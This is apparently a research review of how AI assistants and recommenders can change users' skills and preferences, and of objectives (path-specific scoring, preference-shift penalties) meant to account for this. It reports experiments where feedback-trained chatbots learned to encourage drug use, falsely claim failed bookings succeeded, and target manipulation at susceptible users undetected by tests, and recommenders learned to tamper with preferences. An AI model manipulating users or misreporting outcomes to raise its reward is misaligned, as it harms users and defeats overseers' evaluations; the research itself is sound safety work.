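# Assistant objectives that account for induced changes in users' skills and preferences

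## How an assistant changes its user, and why ordinary objectives miss it

AI assistants answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks; recommender systems pick the next video, post or product that a person sees. Developers train both to increase a numerical score, called the objective. Using such systems for months or years may change what people want and what they can do without help, but most training objectives assign no value to either change. Researchers study how to predict these changes and how to write objectives that account for them. They draw on reinforcement learning, economics and psychology, as well as the old philosophical question of how to act on behalf of someone whose wishes will change.

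*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. It is not obvious which request the assistant should follow. Suppose the developers also trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she drifts into a routine of unhealthy meals and really is satisfied. Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. Her later approval is weak evidence that the assistant did right, because the assistant helped produce that approval.

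A second case concerns skill. An office worker who reads French reasonably well and gets French emails every day turns on automatic translation. The translations are accurate, they save her time, and she never has cause to complain. A year later, she attends a meeting in Lyon without the tool and cannot follow it. Her assisted performance (how well she and the system do together) was excellent all year while her unassisted performance (how well she does once it is gone) fell, and the record of translated emails would not have shown the decline.

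### Rewards, policies and horizons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the system's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, such as "heater on below 70". The transition is how the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off. Together, these make a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

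Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the sum, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight; with $\gamma = 0.5$, it keeps about 0.1%. A myopic system has a horizon of one step, so its objective leaves out everything after that step.

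That description fits much chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the predicted score of the assistant's answers. Lambert points out that the standard version drops most of the machinery above. Each prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the answer earns one score, and the episode ends, so the answer has no effect on the next prompt. Implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, but the discount factor makes no difference when the horizon is one step. Lambert also notes that developers can model longer conversations with a longer horizon. In the single-step version, however, a translation earns the same score whether or not it leaves the reader slightly worse at French.

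### Putting the user into the state

The obvious fix is to treat the user as part of what the system acts on. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) contrast this with standard reinforcement learning, which keeps preferences outside the state as a fixed reward function. In their model, the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs change together under a single transition rule that depends on the AI's action. They also separate the action from the interaction structure (how the system frames options and asks for input), because the trained policy chooses the action and designers choose the structure.

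Their model has no separate entry for skill. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) add one in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. They describe a person by a list of components that includes competence without help, judgment, reliance on the system, motivation, acquired biases and practical control. They then use two equations, where most evaluations use one. The first gives the output of an episode as a function of the person, the AI system, the way it delivers help, and the task. The second gives the person's state at the start of the next episode, which can't be inferred from a high output in the first.

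For most purposes a smaller version will do. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the user's preferences at step $t$ and $k_t$ for the user's skills; together they are the user state. The system takes action $a_t$, and the next state of the world and of the user follows from

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},k_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,k_t,a_t).$$

The objective adds up some score over time, as before. All the difficulty sits in the word "some".

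For skill, at least, one can write down a plausible transition rule. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put skill on a scale from 0 to 1, let it rise with practice and let it decay on tasks that the person hands over. If a person delegates a fixed share $p$ of the work, and $\Delta$ measures the strength of decay relative to learning, skill settles at

$$k^\infty = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

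With $\Delta = 2$, a worker who has half her emails translated ends with a skill level of one third, and one who has a tenth of them translated ends at about 0.82. If reliance instead responds to results, growing whenever the AI outperforms the person, the model has two stable end points, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and total delegation. Small differences at the start can determine which one a person reaches, and a more capable AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to no skill. Huang and Vishnoi chose these formulas because they are tractable and do not claim to have fitted them to people, so the one third illustrates how the model behaves and does not predict a real worker's skill.

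There is a trap in reading skill off unassisted performance. Take away anyone's calculator and they do worse, which may only mean that the calculator was useful. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore define the effect of an interaction history as a difference between two end states: the person after this history, and the same person after some other one. The office worker might have lost French anyway if her job had moved her to the German desk. When the other history is one in which the system did nothing, it is the no-assistance baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the same device for preferences. They imagine a policy that always does nothing, call the course that preferences would then take the natural evolution, and say that a system influences a user if its policy produces a different one. The part of the change due to the system is the induced preference shift. Nobody observes both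 courses in the same person, so any such figure is an estimate. (Experiments have found lost skill after some forms of AI help and not after others.)

### When preferences move

The version of the model in which preferences change has a name, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Carroll and colleagues define it by five items:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, one for each condition that the person's mind may be in;
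- a set $A$ of actions;
- a joint transition $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, by which an action can move both the world and the person;
- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, one for each $\theta$.

The parameter $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the everyday sense. It is this broad because Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about them today, and such techniques cannot cleanly separate a value from a passing hunger or a mistaken belief.

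The last item on the list is new. An ordinary process has one reward function, but a DR-MDP has many, and each can score any event, even one that happens when the person holds quite different preferences. Alice's first instruction requires this because she asked the assistant to refuse *future* requests, which means using her early preferences to score evenings when she will disagree with them. Suppose early Alice scores a refusal at +1 and a delivered burger at −1, and later Alice reverses the signs. Always refusing is the best policy under the first function, and always ordering is the best under the second. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

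### Why skill and preference need different treatment

Changes in skill and changes in preference need different methods, even though both fit into the user state. A change of skill alters how well a person does by a fixed standard, whereas a change of preference alters the standard. The office worker, for example, would agree before and after her year of translations on what it means to understand an email. Huang and Vishnoi can model skill so neatly because an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, scores every task against the same target throughout.

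As an invented example, suppose the worker's skill in French starts at 0.8. If the assistant translates everything, it scores 1 per week, but her skill falls by 0.01 each week. If it gives hints on difficult phrases instead, it scores 0.9 per week because reading takes her longer, and her skill holds steady. After 50 weeks, translation has scored 50 points and left her skill at 0.3, while hints have scored 45 and left it at 0.8. An objective that contains only the weekly score favors translation, whether over 50 weeks, 500 or 5,000. A longer horizon does not change this by itself, because her lost French never lowers the score as long as the assistant is always available.

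If we add a term worth $w$ times her skill at the end of the 50 weeks, hints become the better choice once $0.5w$ exceeds 5, that is, once $w$ exceeds 10. Someone has to choose $w$ or derive it from something like the chance of a meeting in Lyon. Ordinary methods can then solve the problem. But discounting can leave the skill term with almost no effect. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the term keeps only about half a percent of its weight, and $w$ must exceed about 386 before hints become the better choice.

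We can do the same with Alice by adding $\theta$ to the state, so that the system knows on any evening whether she is health-minded or relaxed about food. The reward function then needs a score for "burger delivered, Alice relaxed". Relaxed Alice would give it +1 and health-minded Alice −1, and nothing about the burger, the evening or the transition rule favors either score. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to interpret this larger state. One is to assume that each moment is scored by the preferences Alice has at that moment, an objective they call real-time reward. This is a substantive choice, with poor consequences when the system can alter her preferences. The other is to leave the score unspecified, in which case adding $\theta$ hasn't settled which preferences to use.

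Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any chosen way of scoring whole histories. The state contains everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the full history. But the formalism gives no reason to choose one way of scoring over another. With skill, too, somebody had to supply $w$, but the worker can supply it herself, and in the simple case she gives much the same figure before and after the change. Alice's answer, however, depends on whether she is asked before or after her preferences change, so someone must decide which answer to use.

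In real cases, losing a skill can also change a person's preferences. Someone who can no longer read French may stop caring about French, and would then set a low $w$ where she once set a high one. The assumption of a fixed standard then fails. It seems best to check that assumption in each case, especially for skills that are part of how people see themselves.

### Ignoring, exploiting and freezing

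An objective can mishandle a changing user in three ways. The first is to ignore the change, as single-step RLHF does by construction. *HorizonBench* (2026), which introduces a test of whether assistants keep up with a user's current preferences, notes that models and benchmarks commonly represent preferences as fixed traits. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most metrics and modeling techniques for language models, though a person's goals can shift over months of use. Users still change when the objective ignores it. For example, a user's French may improve or decline as a side effect of the assistant's optimizing for good translations.

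An objective can also reward a system for exploiting the change in its user. The assistant that soothed Alice scored well because she was easier to satisfy when she was less worried. The same can happen with skills. If a company scores its translation tool by the number of emails it translates, a customer who can no longer read French raises the score more than one who can, so a policy that erodes the skill will outscore one that preserves it. Optimization over a long enough horizon can find such a policy even if nobody at the company intends it.

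Freezing is the fault careful designers are most likely to commit. To remove any gain from changing the user, they might learn Alice's preferences on the first day and score everything by those permanently. Carroll and colleagues call the result reward lock-in. Suppose Alice recovers, her doctor says an occasional burger will do no harm, and she sensibly relaxes. The assistant keeps refusing, and its objective may reward it for steering her back toward her old anxieties. The equivalent for skill would be a penalty on any departure from today's level, which would penalize taking French lessons. Preventing one fault tends to introduce another. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

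## Why maximizing satisfaction can reward changing the user

A system gains by changing its user, as Alice's assistant did, if the change lowers satisfaction now but raises it later, over enough steps for the total gain to exceed the loss. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example small enough to work through by hand.

At each step, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. How satisfied he is depends on which Bob is judging:

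| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose training maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's judgment at the time. Over one step, showing conspiracies scores −100 and doing nothing scores +10. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. Over three, they are 100 and 30, so showing conspiracies becomes the best policy. Each further step widens the gap by 90. Bob's objection lowers the total only once, because he no longer objects after the first step.

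Real systems use something close to this objective. Carroll and colleagues point out that when developers train a recommender by reinforcement learning on clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so the sum of clicks is roughly a real-time reward.

If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could try to block the plan by scoring the first step lower than −100. Over 100 steps, influence earns a total of 9,800, compared with 1,000 without it, so he would have to score that step below −8,900, and lower still for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting. The converted Bob could inflate his own scores in return, and each would keep exaggerating to outweigh the other, with no limit.

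We can't tell from the payoffs whether the influence is bad, either. Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs in an example where Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge until she starts moving, and then she is glad of it. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her.

### The theorem behind the example

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases. The user starts in state $s_0$ with preferences $\theta_0$ and can acquire just one other set, $\theta_\Delta$. Nothing happens by chance. The only way to $\theta_\Delta$ is an influence action in some state that the system can reach, and there is no way back. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, when policy $\pi$ starts from state $s$ and preferences $\theta$. Let $\Pi_0$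 be the set of policies that never cause the change, and $s'_\Delta$ the state just after the influence action. Theorem 1 concerns the case in which, for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

$$\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)\;-\;\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\epsilon.$$

If a changed user can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged user could ever be, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the user.

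The proof builds a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and from then on does whatever satisfies the changed user. The route takes a fixed number of steps, so its cost is a fixed amount, which we can call $C$. After that the policy gains on every non-influencing rival by some amount $g$ per step on average, with $g$ larger than $\epsilon$. After $h$ steps its lead is roughly $gh - C$, which must eventually turn positive. For Bob, $g$ is 100 − 10 = 90, and $C$ is 200, because the first step brings −100 where a converted Bob would have given +100. Dividing 200 by 90 gives 2.2, hence the third step. (Strictly, Bob falls outside the theorem because his change is reversible, but the same reasoning works as long as the system keeps showing him conspiracies.)

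The theorem assumes that every step counts equally, so its conclusion may not hold when later steps are discounted. With Bob's payoffs and a discount factor below 0.55, influence doesn't raise the total payoff at any horizon, because the later gains shrink too fast to make up for the first loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, influence raises the total from the third step, as before.

### Clickbait, and what the horizon can cure

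The other example from Carroll and colleagues gives a reason to avoid myopic systems, although some early work recommended them and the argument so far seems to favor them. A site can offer a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement today but leaves the reader disillusioned, and she then values everything on the site less.

Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 10 for news and 12 for clickbait. Clickbait permanently disillusions her, and she then gives 4 for news and 2 for clickbait. A myopic system serves clickbait on the first visit because the immediate reward is higher, then serves news for the other nine. It collects a total of 48, while serving only news would have brought 100. A system that maximizes the total over all ten visits serves news until the last one, when it switches to clickbait because no later visit can be affected. The best policy that Carroll and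 colleagues derive for their version also switches at the end. A system that looks a few steps ahead and replans at every visit never reaches a last step, so it stays with news. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and report that the test succeeded.

Lengthening the horizon therefore allows forms of influence that take many steps, gives influence more time to make up for early losses, and takes later losses into account. The same change could remove the incentive for clickbait and create an incentive to build a nearly addictive habit in the reader. The option with the higher total reward can also change more than once as the horizon grows. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downward. Influence earns less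 in total than doing nothing at horizons up to 5, more from 6 to 15, and less again from 16 on. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that influence was not worthwhile at any horizon in between.

A short horizon helps against influence that takes a long time to carry out or to raise the score. A long horizon helps against influence that the user eventually resents and rates poorly. But a long horizon doesn't help with Bob's conversion, because he stays content, and a short one doesn't help with clickbait, because it raises the score immediately. Neither helps with harms that never affect the score, such as the office worker's loss of French.

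### Early demonstrations in recommender systems

Researchers had found the problem in simulated recommenders some years before. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts better or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in a system's users or data that the system's own behavior causes. They call an incentive hidden when the learner does not act on it, and they warn that a change in the training procedure can make the learner start doing so.

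Their simulated recommender shows how that might happen. It is a population of small neural networks, each trained to predict the current click. That training is myopic on its own, but every so often the procedure replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best. By then, each network's performance depends partly on how it has already changed its users, so the copying can favor networks whose users have become predictable. As a result, the system is effectively optimized over a longer horizon than the networks' own objective specifies. A company that runs two versions of a recommender for three months and keeps the one with better numbers would be doing much the same thing, even if both versions were myopic.

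In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated media recommendation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. It therefore looks ahead by design, without such an outer loop. In the simulation, it learned to exploit what they call user tampering, in which its recommendations shifted the simulated users' preferences about content.

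In simulations like these, the researchers write the rule by which users change. The results show that ordinary algorithms will exploit a way to change users if one exists, but not how strongly it would affect real people. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unknown whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Language models made it possible to test the idea on something closer to a real product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its messages. The researchers converted the ratings to thumbs up or thumbs down and trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs up. They then collected new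 conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising. They generated 128,000 different conversation openings.

One study used four training settings. In one, people describe a destructive urge to a therapy chatbot and reward it for agreeing with them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another, people ask about politics and reward agreement, and the model came to endorse even their most extreme views. In a third, a booking tool fails without the customer seeing the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the customer out of the trip. These behaviors emerged within a few rounds of training.

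Those three settings mostly exploit wishes and blind spots that the user already has. In the fourth, which is closer to Bob's case, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. If he goes ahead, the simulation gives him a pleasant experience, and he rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Training made the model leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the simulation does build in the higher ratings that the model learns to obtain.

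Such training can go wrong even when few users reward bad behavior. Williams and colleagues varied the share of "gameable" therapy users, meaning those who reward such behavior. With as few as 2% gameable users, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This policy scores best because it suits both groups. The harmful replies were so narrowly targeted that standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

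The remedies tested worked only in part. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than no effect. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to steer customers away from booking instead, which the filter missed more often.

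These results came from horizons of one or two messages. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not noticeably increase, which they attributed to a weak optimizer. The experiment therefore supports the lesson of the clickbait example, that myopia is not a safeguard, but hardly tests the theorem about long horizons. It also involved no real users, so learning what real people reward requires other data.

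### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act in ways that conflict with their values. A language model classified the conversations so that no person had to read these private exchanges.

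Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development. The classifier's rating was usually within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so these figures are rough.

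The ratings are more directly relevant to training. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Among conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, approval was still above average when a user had taken on a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not theirs. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low approval to the regret that users often express in such conversations.

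Users rated the assistant lower when they noticed that something had gone wrong, and approved when they ended up believing it. Training on those ratings would discourage influence that users detect and favor influence that lasts. Bob's payoffs follow the same pattern.

However, the data cover each conversation in isolation, so they can't show whether a person's preferences changed over months. People may approve simply because they asked for a decision or a script and got one. The figures also don't measure lost skill, because Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

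Developers also rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Many use a preference model, also called a reward model in RLHF. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. This suggests that the preference model neither encourages disempowerment, as raw approval might, nor discourages it.

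### Cutting the path through the user

If adjusting the horizon cannot remove the incentive, designers can try to change what the assistant gets credit for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second.

A simple diagram of the problem has four items: the system's action, the user's preferences, the rest of the world, and the reward. One route runs from the action through the rest of the world to the reward, as when a recommender finds a good film and the user enjoys it. Another runs through the user's preferences, as when the recommender makes the user easier to please. An optimizer uses both routes. Farquhar and colleagues rely on an earlier result that, for a single decision, a system can have an incentive to control something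 only if arrows lead from the action through that thing to the reward. Their method closes the route through preferences in four steps.

1. Designers decide which part of the state is "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Here that part is the user's preferences.
2. In the model used for scoring, they delete the arrows that lead into later preferences from the system's actions and from the rest of the world. Deleting only the direct arrow from the action would leave a detour open, because an action can change the world and the world can then change the user.
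3. They replace the user's actual later preferences with a forecast of what those preferences would have been under a default action, such as doing nothing.
4. They train the system on the reward its action would bring if the user's preferences followed that forecast.

In symbols, with $Z_t$ for the preferences at step $t$, $a$ for the action under review and $\bar a$ for the default, the score is

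$$U(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \;\Big|\; \text{take } a,\ \text{set } Z_t \text{ to its value under } \bar a\Big].$$

Designers can forecast preferences by simulating a default policy they trust, applying a rule about how preferences usually evolve, or assuming they will stay as they are today. The forecast must not depend on the action being evaluated.

This works when applied to Bob as he starts out. In the forecast, he stays his ordinary self at every step, so showing him conspiracies scores −100 each time, never +100, and doing nothing scores highest at every horizon.

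The method lets an agent respond to changes in the delicate part of the world without gaining anything by causing them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person in to earn 10. If the score holds the person's position fixed, the short route earns nothing, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route.

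The arrows are deleted only from the scoring model, so an action chosen for other reasons can still change the user in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues showed this using the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Compared with ordinary training, all three kinds of forecast slowed the drift in preferences at about the same accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

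The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do much harm. They suggest political beliefs as a possible example, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also note that stability could fail if the content that most interests someone today happens to radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize people simply by showing them what interests them. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence broadly enough to include this case, but under the narrower definition that Farquhar and colleagues use, the method has removed the incentive. Limiting the drift itself requires a further measure, such as a penalty on the shift.

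The forecast is another weak point. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the score without further assumptions, because the score combines a world where the system has acted and a user it has not affected. Designers have to simulate the user or approximate the score.

Cutting the path can also leave out a harm that should count. Suppose the reader still trusts the news site, and her trust is treated as part of her preferences. Under the default, plain news, she is predicted to go on trusting the site. Her later disillusionment is therefore left out of the score, and clickbait scores 12 against 10, so the system serves clickbait just as the myopic one did. Carroll and colleagues find the same failure in a closely related objective, which scores actions by the preferences users would have had without the system. A designer can avoid it by leaving trust out of the delicate part, as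 Farquhar and colleagues do with users' loyalty in their simulation. Losing the reader's trust then lowers the system's score, but the system again has an incentive to influence that trust, whether by serving better news or by less honest means.

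## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

The path-specific method depends on a forecast of what users would want under a default policy, and it doesn't limit the drift a recommender causes as a side effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a recommender's existing records to address both problems. They suggest that before deploying a new policy, a company should estimate how it would change users' preferences and train it with a penalty for changes the company has no reason to trust. The objective still includes an incentive to make users easier to please, but the penalty counts against it.

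### Estimating preferences from choices

A recommender never observes a preference. It observes the list of items it offered, called a slate, and the item the user picked. Carroll and colleagues represent both preferences and items as lists of numbers. If $u_t$ stands for a user's preferences at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the item she picks, the value she gets from it, which they call engagement, is

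$$\hat r_t(u_t)=u_t^\top x_t.$$

In their simulation, each list is a vector of two numbers with length 1, so every preference and item is a direction on a circle. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences, so the value is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Getting from picks to preferences requires a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each pick for a user with given preferences. Carroll and colleagues assume a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

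$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t=x)$ is the share of items in the slate that are of type $x$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what she values most. With $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she always takes the best match.

They don't assume a rule for how preferences change. The simulations by Krueger and colleagues and by Evans and Kasirzadeh had such a rule written in by hand, whereas here a neural network learns it from the records:

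1. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes in a user's slates and picks so far and outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step.
2. The choice model combines that distribution with the next slate to predict her next pick.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the pick she really made more probable. Over many users, the network can predict well only if it tracks how preferences respond to slates.
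4. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the designers start from a user's real record and let the new policy choose a slate. They draw a simulated pick from the predicted distribution, add both to the record, and repeat. They average many such runs, called rollouts.

These users have already spent time with the old policy, which may have changed them, and a forecast that starts from today doesn't account for that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices. A third network starts from those preferences and predicts what the user would want now if they had used a different policy from the start.

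### Scoring each pick three times

The penalty requires a safe shift, a course of preference change that designers agree to trust. Carroll and colleagues offer two. The cruder one is no change at all, which keeps the initial preferences $u_0$ as the standard. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the course that preferences would take under a recommender that picks its slates at random. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and take in all the content and decide freely what to consume. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's control over what a user sees, so it serves as a rough no-assistance baseline.

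They then define the distance between the shift that a policy $\pi$ induces and a safe shift:

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The distance from a user's safe preferences is how much more she values her picks than she would have valued the same picks with those preferences. Suppose her safe preferences are her initial ones, which point to 130°, and the system offers an item at 80°. The item is worth cos 50°, or about 0.64, to her. Once the system has moved her preferences to 80°, the same item is worth 1. The extra 0.36 looks like better service if the system is judged by engagement, but under this measure it is a departure from her initial preferences.

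Training subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Each distance contains the engagement term, so we can collect terms and divide by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$ (provided the two weights add up to less than 1). The objective for each step becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top\big(u_t^{\pi}+w_1u_0+w_2u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big)\Big],$$

where $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for her preferences after a random feed, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ after the division. In other words, the objective scores every pick three times: by her current preferences, by her initial ones, and by those she would have had with a random feed. Weights of one third on each distance give the three scores equal weight, as in the experiments. (Scoring by the third set alone is a possible objective in its own right, which Carroll and colleagues analyzed in 2024.)

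Suppose a random feed would have taken this user from 130° to 80°, and compare three places where she might end up:

| Her preferences and her pick | By current preferences | By initial preferences (130°) | By random-feed preferences (80°) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 80° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |

All three score the same on engagement alone. On the sum, 270° scores lowest and the other two tie. A compromise at 105° would have the highest sum, about 2.8.

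The third term resembles the path-specific score of Farquhar and colleagues, but it scores the item that the user picks from the slate after the system has changed her. If her preferences drift to 270°, she picks items near 270°, which score badly by her safe preferences. Drift therefore lowers the system's score even when it is accidental, which creates an incentive to prevent drift but also to hold her preferences in place. Carroll and colleagues see this danger in the first distance and do not want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

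The distance can also miss a preference shift. If the user's preferences move from 130° to 80° but she picks only items at 105°, she values those items equally under her old and new preferences, so the distance is zero despite the 50° shift. The formula measures whether her consumption has come to suit her new preferences better than her old ones. Designers who care about the shift itself would need another distance, which the framework allows.

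### The test on simulated users

Checking estimated preferences requires knowing the true ones, so Carroll and colleagues ran their tests on simulated users. They adapted the users from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, who propose that people partly choose the worldviews by which they judge their experiences. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write one form of the problem as

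$$\max_{\alpha'\in[0,1]}\;(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha',z(\alpha'))+\lambda\,U(\alpha,z(\alpha')).$$

The person holds worldview $\alpha$ and considers adopting $\alpha'$, under which she would take the action $z(\alpha')$. She judges that action partly by the new worldview and partly, with weight $\lambda$, by her current one.

Let 1 stand for complete ambition and 0 for complete devotion to leisure. A demanding job is worth 10 to someone at 1 and nothing to someone at 0, an easy job is worth nothing to someone at 1 and 6 to someone at 0, and people in between take the weighted average. Someone at 0.3 prefers the easy job, by 4.2 to 3. With $\lambda=0.5$, becoming wholly ambitious and taking the demanding job scores 6.5, while becoming wholly leisure-minded and taking the easy job scores 5.1. She therefore becomes wholly ambitious, even though she currently prefers the easy job. Bernheim and colleagues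 prove that the solution to their problem always lies at one of the extremes. In this example, that is because once she has settled on a job, she gains by valuing it as highly as possible.

The simulated users drift in a similar way toward preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, with a weight of 0.9 on their existing preferences. They base that expectation on the latest slate and exaggerate whatever was common in it. The simulation cubes the shares, so a slate of 60% sport and 40% politics leads a user to expect about 77% sport. A recommender can therefore shift preferences by filling its slates with one kind of item.

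Carroll and colleagues also gave the recommender an incentive to shift preferences. All the users start near 130°, and their choices are most consistent around 80°, where $\beta$ peaks at 1, and around 270°, where it peaks at 4. By the choice formula, a user offered an evenly mixed slate picks items worth about 0.45 on average at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°. Both regions attract preferences, but the second yields far more reward. With a random feed, most users drifted toward the first region. Long-horizon training drove them to the second, and myopic training pushed them the same way less strongly.

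The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories, each with 10 steps. The network estimated users' next preferences almost as accurately as a calculation that knew the true rule of change. Carroll and colleagues then trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the true preferences:

| Training | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
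| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
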